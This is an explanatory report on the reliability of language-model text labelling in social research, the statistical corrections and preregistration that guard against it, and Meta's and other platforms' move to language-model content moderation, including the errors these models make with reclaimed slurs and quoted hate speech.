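| Type II | Model labels miss a difference that human labels show | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
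| Type S | Both show a difference, but in opposite directions | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Type M | Both show a difference in the same direction; average error in its size | 40.5% | 77.1% | n/a |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | Half the sum of Types I, II and S | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about half the time, hardly better than random labels. These rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The share of published findings based on model labels that are wrong could differ, because it depends on how many of the hypotheses people test are true. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size was within 10% of the correct value in only 2.7% of cases.

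The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. High accuracy gave limited protection. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time. Neither agreement between human annotators nor passing the alt-test guaranteed sound conclusions.

Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts a wrong conclusion. The factors they tested explained only about 15% of the total variance, so whether a particular conclusion will be wrong remains largely unpredictable. Of the explained variance, 57% came from whether the test found a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from how close the result was to the significance threshold, and 8% from the labels' F1 score. Whether the prompt included worked examples and how detailed it was together accounted for less than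 1%.

In calculating the 31%, the researchers counted a conclusion as wrong whenever the two sets of labels gave p-values on opposite sides of 0.05, even if one was 0.04 and the other 0.06. Error rates approached 70% near this threshold, and some of those errors reflect differences too small to matter. But errors were also common far from the threshold, and the researchers report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. For tasks with several annotators, they removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, so the models were tested on the clearer cases.

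The other limit is the age of the models, all 18 of which belong to the generation of Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Larger models did better, but the gains were levelling off. Risk fell by 13.6 points between the Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters, but by only 5 points between those with eight billion and seventy billion. The experiment would have to be repeated to find out whether the risk is much below 31% with the models of 2026.

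### Picking the labels that give the desired result

A researcher who wants a particular finding can try several models and prompts and report only the combination that produces it. Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions, intended or not, that result from the choice of model, prompt and settings. To measure how easy deliberate manipulation would be, they counted the hypotheses for which at least one of their model and prompt combinations gave a chosen wrong result.

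At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Where there was a real difference, some combination hid it for 98.1% of the hypotheses and some combination reversed its direction for 68.3%. A manipulator limited to the seven best models could still invent a difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses without one and hide a real difference for 68.1% of the others. Nearly every hypothesis also had at least one combination that gave the correct result, so a reader who sees only one combination can't tell whether the researcher reported a correct result or chose the combination to get a particular answer.

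Prompts can explain little of the risk and still make manipulation easy. The regression measured whether certain kinds of prompt do better on average, and they barely do. A manipulator needs only a prompt that happens to move a few labels in the desired direction for one hypothesis, whatever its average performance.

Developers can exploit the same freedom when models grade other models. Messing cites work showing that a developer tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch and published only the best score. From his sample of matches, he estimates that picking the best of 27 versions would raise a model's score by about 45 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess) with human votes, enough to change the order of neighbouring models. The gain would be 56 points with a single model and prompt as the judge, and 32 points when averaging over three judges and five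 prompts.

### Correcting the model with a human sample

Researchers can keep most of the savings of machine labelling if people label a random sample of the texts and the difference between the two sets of labels serves as a correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed prediction-powered inference in 2023, and Egami and colleagues proposed the closely related design-based supervised learning in the same year. For a simple average, the corrected estimate is

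θ̂ = m̄_N + (h̄_n − m̄_n)

Here m̄_N is the model's average on a large number N of texts. On a separate random sample of n texts, h̄_n is the average of the human labels and m̄_n is the model's average. Because the sample is random, m̄_N and m̄_n have the same expected value, so they cancel in expectation. This leaves the expected average of the human labels, however biased the model is.

Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 posts as hostile. On a separate random sample of 500 posts, people mark 24% as hostile and the model marks 29%. The model marks 6.5% of the sample that people do not, and fails to mark 1.5% that people do, so its rate is 5 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting those 5 points from the original 30% gives a corrected estimate of 25%.

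The estimate's uncertainty comes from the 500-post sample and from the model's average on the 10,000 posts. In the sample, the human label minus the model's label, counting hostile as 1 and harmless as 0, is −1 for 6.5% of posts, +1 for 1.5% and 0 for the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.08 − 0.05² = 0.0775, and dividing it by 500 gives 0.000155. The variance of the model's average adds 0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000 = 0.000021. The square root of the sum is 0.0133, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.6 percentage points.

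| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels on 10,000 posts, uncorrected | 30% | ±0.9 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 24% | ±3.7 points |
| Model labels corrected with the 500 human labels | 25% | ±2.6 points |

Getting a margin of 2.6 points from human labels alone would take about 1,040 labels, so using the model saves roughly half the human work. That saving depends on how often the model's labels match the human ones. If they differed on more than about 17% of the posts, with the model's average still five points too high, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the 500 human labels alone. Some versions of the method therefore multiply both model averages by whichever weight between 0 and 1 gives the smallest margin, with a weight of 0 leaving an estimate based only on the human labels.

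Regressions need a corrected value for each text rather than a single average. In the form that Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, give for design-based supervised learning, the value for text i is

ỹ_i = ĝ_i + (R_i / π_i)(h_i − ĝ_i)

Here ĝ_i is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and other known facts about the text. R_i is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability that the text was chosen for human labelling. Suppose people label a random 5% of the texts. A text with a prediction of 0.3 keeps that value if nobody labels it. If a person labels it as hostile (1), its value becomes 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.3. This is too large to be a sensible label for one text because it also represents nineteen others that nobody checked, but the values are right on average. The researcher then uses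 these values as ordinary labels in the regression.

The method requires every text to have a known, nonzero probability π_i of being selected for checking. People may check difficult texts more often, because dividing by π_i adjusts for this. But if they check only the difficult ones, they learn nothing about the model's errors on the rest.

### What the correction costs

Accounting for the model's labelling errors widens the margin of error, so a study will miss more real effects. Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method that concentrates human labelling on texts where the model is likely to be wrong. Without a correction, mixing human and model labels produced false positives for 30 to 38% of hypotheses where there was no real difference. The related method reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised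 learning also reduced it considerably. But the corrected tests missed or reversed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than tests on the uncorrected mixture did.

Using only human labels often worked better. Regressions on 100 human labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, less often than regressions on 100,000 uncorrected model labels, though such a small sample will miss many real differences. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used the models.

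In the worked example, the model halved the number of human labels needed, but it disagreed with people on only 8% of posts. The 37 tasks behind this result include many on which the model did poorly. The comparison may also favour human labels, because the human sample could make up as much as 70% of a dataset, and a regression on most of the data will tend to agree with one on all of it. For a researcher with a million posts and money for 500 human labels, a corrected estimate from an accurate model may still be the better choice. The researcher can check this by calculating both margins from the sample.

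### Human labels that are wrong or divided

The correction moves the estimate towards what the human labellers would have said. Suppose that 30% of the posts in the worked example were really hostile, and that the labellers missed a fifth of them. They would have marked 24% as hostile, and the correction would have changed the model's estimate from the correct 30% to 25%.

Chew and Williams address this problem for projects in which ordinary annotators label the sample and an expert reviews part of it. Their method applies the correction twice, first using the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels and then using those labels to correct the model's. In simulations and on partly simulated data from Wikipedia discussions, the method kept the intended coverage and reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the annotators' labels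 contained useful information.

The expert must review a sample of the texts on which the annotators agree, as well as those on which they disagree, because a label they agree on may be wrong. Every text on which they agree must have a known chance of review, which can be lower than for the disputed texts but not zero. The method also treats the expert's decisions as correct, so if the expert misunderstands what counts as hostile, the estimate will have the same error.

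Questions of taste or offence may have no single correct label, so *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates a separate average for each group of people. Using ratings by people of different ages of how offensive Reddit comments are, the paper checks whether 95% intervals based on GPT-5.2's ratings contain each age group's average. Averaged over three age groups, the intervals did so only 12% of the time with a plain prompt, 13% when the prompt told the model to answer as a person with certain characteristics, and 53% when it included a few human ratings as examples. With the correction, the figure was 95%. The test was narrow, with 1,000 ratings and 20 repetitions, but it shows that even a recent model can be badly wrong about a group's opinions.

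Correcting each group separately requires enough human labels from every group, especially those for which the model is least accurate. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore shifted some of the human labelling to the groups the model represented worst, here raters over 50. Compared with random sampling, this slightly reduced the average error in offensiveness ratings for that group, from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points, but raised it across all age groups from 3.9 to 6.0.

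### Committing to the settings in advance

Even with a correction, a researcher can try ten prompts and report the most convenient result. Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and methods, including the models, prompts and settings, before running the analysis. Reporting results for every registered combination makes manipulation harder still, because a finding then has to appear in several of them.

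Preregistration normally works because the data do not exist yet. But if the language model is already available, a researcher can run the whole analysis in private, find a prompt that gives the result they want and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on existing models and register it together with rules for which future models qualify. They would then run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration.

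They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written. The answer should be none, since the reviews predate public chatbots. The second was how often people had eaten fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days. The answer should be half the time. They tried 11 ways of prompting and running the models, some designed to push the answer in one direction, on 20 models from four companies. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the review question and 72.7% for the calorie question.

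Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. Seven set-ups had produced false findings on the previous model, and six of them no longer did so on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying release. However, the experiment counted a shift of three percentage points as a false finding, and a shift that small can arise by chance in a sample of 100 diets. Chance shifts tend to disappear on a second attempt whatever the model, so the protection against deliberate manipulation may be weaker than these rates suggest, though the researchers report that it remained substantial under several stress tests. Changing the model would also not remove a mistake that old and new models share, and the mistake about border control may be one of these.

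Thomas and colleagues provide a template for what to register. It covers the exact prompts, temperature and other settings, whether the model labels texts one at a time or in batches, the dataset and its version, and the calculation that turns the labels into a result. Researchers must also define which answers count as invalid, how they will handle them, and how many would lead them to reject the model and wait for another. The rules for qualifying models must be precise enough for an outsider to apply them to any newly released model.

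Researchers have to make some choices before the final analysis, even if they don't formally register them. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to decide in advance how much agreement with human labels their question requires, and to leave the human labels used for the final check out of the prompts. If researchers revise a prompt until it does well on those labels, the score will overstate how well it does on other texts.

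Fang and colleagues also warn that companies can change an online model without notice or withdraw old versions, so recording the model's name and settings may not be enough to repeat a study. Baumann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the human and model labels along with the analysis code. Other researchers could then check the model's errors and apply a different correction even after the model is no longer available.

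## How do platforms moderate with language models, and what has happened since?

Large platforms use language models mainly to review posts that older filters can't settle and that used to go to human reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case. By June 2026 it had reportedly moved about half of its human review requests to language models. Meta claims the models make fewer mistakes than people, but some of its employees say the models often remove harmless posts. Meta has published too little about its tests for outsiders to judge which account is right.

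### One post from upload to appeal

Suppose someone posts a video on Facebook that seems to show a politician insulting refugees. An automated detector may flag it, or another user may report it. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, describes one detector for posts that may cause harm and are likely to spread widely.

As at OpenAI, small, fast classifiers usually score posts before a language model does. Meta's system also combines language models with older algorithms that filter and classify content, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Posts with low scores stay up, and the platform may let the classifier remove posts with very high scores without further review. The posts in between used to go into a queue for human reviewers, most urgent first, and reviewers might never see a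 post near the bottom.

A language model now handles many of the cases in that queue. It receives the policy and the post and returns a decision. The platform then removes the post, shows it to fewer people, labels it, penalises the account or does nothing. It notifies the person who posted of any removal. Meta has also introduced an AI support assistant that explains why a post was removed and how to appeal (Meta, 2026). People usually handle appeals at Meta, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, but some appeals get no human review. The last resort is the Oversight Board, which takes very few cases.

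The first filter raises the language model's precision but keeps some violations from reaching it. Suppose a filter passes on only 20,000 of the million posts in the earlier example, including 9,000 of the 10,000 violating ones. If the model is still right about 95% of each kind, it flags 8,550 violating posts and 550 of the 11,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 94% instead of 16%. But the system catches only 85.5% of all violations, because the filter removes 1,000 and the model misses another 450. The real precision would probably be lower than 94%, since the harmless posts that get through a filter are those that most resemble violations.

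### When the policy is the prompt

Human reviewers learn a policy through training, examples and conversations with colleagues, and they interpret it in slightly different ways. A language model works from the wording it receives. As Palla and colleagues pointed out, an ambiguous phrase in a prompt can therefore affect every case.

A moderation decision can depend on how a reviewer reads one phrase, as a dispute between Meta and the Oversight Board shows. Meta's rules forbid accusing a whole group, such as refugees, of serious crimes. *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (Oversight Board, 2026) considers a fake video in which a Scottish councillor appears to welcome refugees even if they commit rape. Meta thought this referred to some refugees, while most of the Board's members thought it referred to refugees in general. A hundred human reviewers would probably have split too,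 and would have removed some copies of the video. A model with one fixed prompt is more likely to decide nearly all copies the same way. The platform could reverse all of those decisions at once by adding a sentence to the prompt on how to read statements about "refugees" that don't specify "some" or "all".

The platform can therefore correct a known mistake quickly, once it has tested the new prompt on posts labelled by experts. The test has to cover the other rules too, because an edit that fixes one kind of case can change the model's decisions on others.

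Working from a prompt also means the rules a platform applies can come to differ from those it publishes. Meta says its Community Standards, the rules users can read, are not changing as it brings in the new systems. But rewriting the prompt or replacing the model can each change the results, even if the public rules stay the same. A platform that rents a model from another company may not control when the model is replaced. One that downloads a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

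### Meta's announcement of March 2026

Meta had used AI in moderation since 2017, according to Arab48, but mostly as trained classifiers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published that December, reported that language models had detected celebrity impersonation better than both the company's automated systems and its reviewers. The company planned to move to such models "over the next few years" and to use less human review.

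On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools run on large language models and that the contractors include Accenture. Meta gave several results from early tests.

| Area | Result that Meta reported |
|---|---|
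| Attempts to steal login details | 5,000 a day found and stopped that no review team had caught |
| Impersonation of celebrities | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as much violating content found as by review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Scam ads and other serious violations in ads | 7% fewer views |

Only the result on sexual solicitation compares the models with people on both missed violations and mistakes. A count of scams stopped does not measure how many legitimate messages the system also blocked. The examples also come mostly from fraud and impersonation, where a fake web address or a sudden change of password can expose the offender. They provide little evidence of how well the models handle satire, political argument or hateful speech, where the same words may break the rules in one post but not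 in another.

Meta also said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with "around 80 languages" before. The improvement is hard to judge because the first figure counts people and the second counts languages, and 80 widely spoken languages could already cover most people online. A system can also cover a language without being accurate in it.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said it would compare each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had consistently beaten its existing systems in all its tests. People would still make the most important decisions, such as the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account. Meta promised that users could still appeal the removal of a single post, but did not promise that a person would read the appeal.

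The Oversight Board's leaders responded within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues). They welcomed the plan's possible benefits but asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

### Half of the human review requests

The change went faster than "the next few years" suggested. On 25 June 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta had moved about 50% of human review requests to language models and aimed to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year (iFeng, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求*, 2026). The sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta denied that saving money was the purpose.

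Accounts of the article differ on when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025, but iFeng, Ekonomichna Pravda and World Journal's *Meta加速AI取代人工審查 年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出* give "this year", meaning 2026. The later date fits Meta's documents, which in December 2025 still described tests and a future transition.

The 50% is a share of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all posts or all removals, many of which were already automatic. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) goes further than the other accounts by treating the 90% target as a share of staff. Meta could automate 90% of the requests for some types of content and still need many reviewers for the rest, especially if it automates the quick cases first.

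According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals, which include many difficult examples but also the reviewers' mistakes. As fewer people review posts, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train its models on when slang and tactics change.

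Some employees were already telling the newspaper that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good enough measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Meta's main evidence for replacing human reviewers with language models comes from tests since March. It told the Financial Times that the models had on average made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, and had found 10% more actual violations.

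Meta has not said how many posts it tested, which ones, or in which languages. It has not said whether "mistake" means a wrongful removal, a missed violation or either. It also has not said who decided which answer was right when the model and the reviewer disagreed. In November, Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) still found no description of the method and no independent check.

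The number of wrongful removals depends on what "13% fewer mistakes" means. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Finding 10% more violations would raise correct removals from 900 to 990. If 13% fewer mistakes means 13% fewer wrongful removals, there would be 87. If it means that the share of removals that are wrongful falls by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, there would be about 94.

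Both figures assume that the model judges the same posts the reviewers did. But a model is cheaper, so the platform can have it judge more. With 20% more posts of the same kind, wrongful removals would rise to 104 on the first definition and 113 on the second. Meta's models could therefore make fewer mistakes per post, as the company says, even while more people lose posts they should have kept, as its employees say.

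An average improvement can also hide worse moderation for some users. If 80% of the reviewers' mistakes were in English and a few other large languages, and the models cut those by 25%, mistakes in all other languages could rise by 35% and the total would still be 13% lower. The results also seem to vary a lot between policies. In March, Meta reported over 60% fewer mistakes on sexual solicitation. If that figure and the later average use the same measure, the gains on some other policies must be well below 13%, and enforcement of a few may have got worse.

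In November, Meta gave the same two numbers as the results of its "latest tests". Either it was repeating the results from before June, or new tests happened to give identical results even though it had told employees to change models. Meta has not said which model the numbers are for.

### Meta's published error rates

Meta publishes one measure of wrongful removals, "enforcement precision", which is the share of removals that were correct. For the third quarter of 2025 it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Together that is over 570,000 a day. Even if the models cut every kind of wrongful removal by 13%, nearly 46 million would remain each quarter.

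By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision did not fall sharply while language models took over half of the review requests, and on Instagram it seems to have improved. These figures support Meta's case better than the 13% figure, because they cover real removals worldwide. But they combine decisions by people, old classifiers and language models, so they can't show how well the language models performed. Meta had also been reducing mistakes since January 2025 by using its automated systems more selectively, which may explain some of the improvement.

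A platform can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. To see whether more harmful posts are getting through, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that are of posts that break the rules. Prevalence stayed about the same for most policies in the first half of 2026. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models for the drop. Violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to world events.

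The fall in nudity is hard to interpret because Meta was changing how it measures prevalence at the same time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that AI tools would help with the measurement from the next report on. Changes in labelling had affected the figures before, as when Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. If the model that removes posts and the model that measures what is left both miss the same kind of post, measured prevalence will fall even though those posts are still on the platform.

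The same document mentions a bug in the last quarter of 2025 that more than doubled wrongful removals for what Meta calls a very brief period. The quarterly averages barely reflect the increase.

### Reports and appeals that nobody read

The Oversight Board's decisions of 17 September 2026 concern the opposite mistake, leaving harmful posts up. In the case of the Scottish councillor, a user posted the fake video in November 2025. The councillor and another person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed, and no person reviewed the appeals either. One of them then appealed to the Board, which ordered Meta to remove the video, ten months after it was posted.

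The second video showed a young Muslim woman in Europe who campaigns on women's health. Someone had altered an interview with her so that she appeared to give absurd health advice. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*, writes that Meta's systems automatically closed a report and an appeal, and that Meta removed the video once the Board got involved. But according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), the company found no violation and left the video up until the Board overruled it. The Board held that the video broke Meta's rules on bullying and harassment.

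In a June 2026 decision, the Oversight Board described another such case, involving an Instagram video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman in a tight dress. Meta's detector for harmful posts had flagged it the day after it appeared, two users had reported it and one had appealed, but nobody at Meta had reviewed it.

This can't all be blamed on language models. The videos of the councillor and the woman in the dress appeared before Meta's March announcement, and the problem was that their cases never reached a reviewer. Human review might not have helped the councillor, because when the Board asked Meta to look at her video, the company still concluded that it broke no rule, and a minority of the Board agreed that it was not hate speech. But these cases weaken Meta's assurance that users can appeal if they think it has made a mistake, because when an appeal closes without review, Meta corrects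 nothing and learns nothing about how often its systems are wrong.

Meta said it would comply with both decisions within seven days, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* (2026). Meta does not have to follow the Board's wider recommendations. TechCentral.ie's *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* reports twelve recommendations across the two cases, including tougher penalties for accounts that repeatedly post deceptive AI material and wider use of warning labels. The Board also wants Meta to prioritize AI-generated content that users report.

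### What employees told the Guardian

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with anonymous Meta employees. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes one who called the situation "really a mess" and had tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a short news report on the interviews, says that layoffs had cut some teams by half or two thirds.

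The remaining employees spoke of "skeleton teams". They said the AI systems misread context, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Because the systems work so fast, each flaw affects more people than one reviewer's bad judgement would. Wrongful removals had also become harder to reverse, even for users who knew someone at the company.

Meta answered that the same rules apply to everyone and that claims of political bias were baseless, and it repeated its test results. This does not address the employees' claims about particular languages or appeals. However, a few anonymous employees can't know the error rate across billions of posts, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reason to dislike the system that replaced those colleagues. Some suspected that Meta adjusts its algorithms for political reasons, but they told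 the Guardian that this was hard to verify.

Outside counts of wrongful removals are weak evidence as well. Several reports on the interviews cite Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, as counting 210 account removals on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. According to Infobae, the 657 incidents come from all platforms, and only 514 were on Meta's. That is still a steep rise, but it may partly reflect the group becoming better known and receiving more complaints. The group's records do not establish that each decision was wrong or that AI made it. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 have a documented response.

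### TikTok and YouTube

Other platforms also make most of their removals automatically, though their figures rarely separate language models from older tools. TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* for the first quarter of 2025 counts about 211 million removed videos, about 184 million (87%) of them removed by automated systems. TikTok later restored about 7.5 million videos, fewer than 4% of those removed. Restorations include only the mistakes that somebody found, so this share is not comparable with Meta's error rate of about 10%.

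When the pandemic sent its reviewers home in the spring of 2020, YouTube let its automated systems remove more videos without human review. According to its *Community Guidelines enforcement* report, removals rose from about 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 49%.

Those systems were far cruder than today's language models, and YouTube had knowingly accepted more wrongful removals to avoid leaving harmful videos up, so the episode is a poor guide to how often Meta's models are wrong. It does show that a jump in successful appeals is an early warning that automation is going badly. This works only if someone reviews the appeals independently. If the same model judges the post and the appeal, it may reject the appeal for the same wrong reason, and the success rate will stay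 low.

### The case for automating

No platform of Meta's size could have people check everything. Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts and other items each quarter. Even 100 billion a quarter would be more than a billion a day. A reviewer who judged one item every 30 seconds for eight hours would get through 960, so Meta would need over a million reviewers working every day.

For many posts, the alternative to a language model is no review. A model could have read the reports about the councillor's video within seconds, for example, and even a mediocre one might have spotted the problem. The same is true of posts in languages for which a platform employs few or no reviewers. Aswad and colleagues list better moderation in such languages among the plan's possible benefits, along with fewer wrongful removals and clearer explanations to users. The employees dispute whether Meta's models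 are accurate enough in these languages, and error rates for each language would help considerably to settle the question.

Automation can also spare moderators some harmful work. They spend their days looking at violence and abuse, often for low pay. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*, contract workers in Kenya sued Meta, saying the work paid about $1.50 an hour and left them with post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental illness. Meta says its new systems are suited to tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic content.

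People will still have to view some graphic material to label examples for training and testing the models, and to judge the hardest cases. But a model that reliably recognises a beheading video could spare thousands of reviewers from watching copies of it. Moderators may not see this as a simple gain, because contractors are the first to lose their jobs when Meta lets their employers' contracts lapse, and ending the work does not treat the illnesses it has already caused.

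## Which posts do language models misjudge?

Language models most often misjudge posts whose wording doesn't match their meaning. They flag harmless posts that contain offensive words and pass hostile posts without any. The verdict can also depend on who the post is about, which model the platform uses and how the platform words its rule. Much of the published testing used models from 2024, and newer models make some of these errors less often.

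### Ugly words and hostile intent

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) split moderation into three rules. The first forbids posts dominated by offensive wording, the second posts whose author intends or endorses harm, and the third instructions or details that a reader could copy. The researchers had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older open models apply each rule separately to texts from four public collections.

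The wording rule exempted mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe or repeated, but the models often flagged them anyway. On a collection of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of those that broke the wording rule but judged only 63% of all comments correctly. Under the intent rule, it judged 91% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the hostile ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 25%. Few of the comments were hostile, so a model could miss most of them and still have high accuracy.

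The models also tended to give the same verdict whichever rule they were applying. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, some texts broke either the intent rule or the instructions rule, but not both. GPT-5.2 got both verdicts right on 17% of these texts and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 7%, whereas guessing each verdict at random would get both right on 25%. When a user asked how to kill someone and get away with it, Llama 3.1 70B flagged the question under both rules, although it contains no instructions. A platform that bans instructions but allows discussion of dangerous subjects therefore can't assume that its model will distinguish between the two.

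The reference labels came from another language model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features, such as how explicit the wording was. Fixed formulas turned the scores into verdicts. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority agreed with the labels for wording on 82% of the texts, for intent on 84% and for instructions on 98%. Some of the apparent errors are therefore open to dispute. But even if a fifth of the labels in the two-rule comparison were wrong, a model that followed the rules would have scored about 80%.

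Quotation matters most for counter-speech, in which people repeat hateful words to condemn them. Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which systems censored counter-speech when they confused using a phrase with mentioning it. In the same work, teaching the systems this distinction helped.

### One rule, two readings

Suppose a platform has the rule "Remove posts containing dehumanising language about immigrants," and a nurse writes, "Vermin, he called us. Vermin who dressed his mother's wounds. See you at the polls." The rule's wording allows two readings. One model applies "containing" literally and removes the post because the word "vermin" appears in it. Another applies the rule only to posts that dehumanise immigrants, and leaves this one up because the nurse is objecting to the word.

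The platform could add an exception for quotations that the post's author rejects. An exception for all quotations would keep the nurse's post up, but it would also protect "Vermin, he called them. About time somebody said it." To apply the narrower exception, the model must judge the author's intent, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the online comments.

Current models differ in this way when they apply real rules. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models that process both text and images applied the written policy of the social network Bluesky and usually gave the same label. When Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 agreed on the label, the two models also cited each rule at similar rates (a correlation of 0.87). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.48, so many disagreements came from applying different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers checked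 the disagreements for a clearly better interpretation, and their preferences varied with the type of disagreement.

A change to the rest of the prompt can also change the verdict. Kath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the same model rated an implicitly abusive sentence as harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) instructed four models to answer as people with different personality types, which affected their hate-speech verdicts. The verdicts of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, differed substantially from one personality to the next. Platforms are unlikely to assign a personality type, but many prompts begin by telling the model to act as an expert moderator. Kath and colleagues report that this can improve accuracy, so a platform should test that line as carefully as the rule.

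### Reclaimed slurs, dialect and the speaker's identity

Members of a group sometimes use a slur against that group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how well automated systems recognise this. The test used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, one against Black people, one against gay people and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems were four general-purpose language models, four models built for moderation, and Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that many platforms used and Google is retiring.

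The systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 (kappa). For the anti-Black slur, nearly every system did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so calling every post reclaimed would have been about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model exceeded that accuracy, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

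Definitions raised some models' scores and lowered others, including that of Llama 3.1 8B. For ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is allowed. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but partly because it became more lenient overall. The estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so more real abuse could get through.

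The definitions also changed the models' explanations. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations for labelling the anti-Black slur derogatory. So these explanations, too, are weak evidence of how the models produced their labels.

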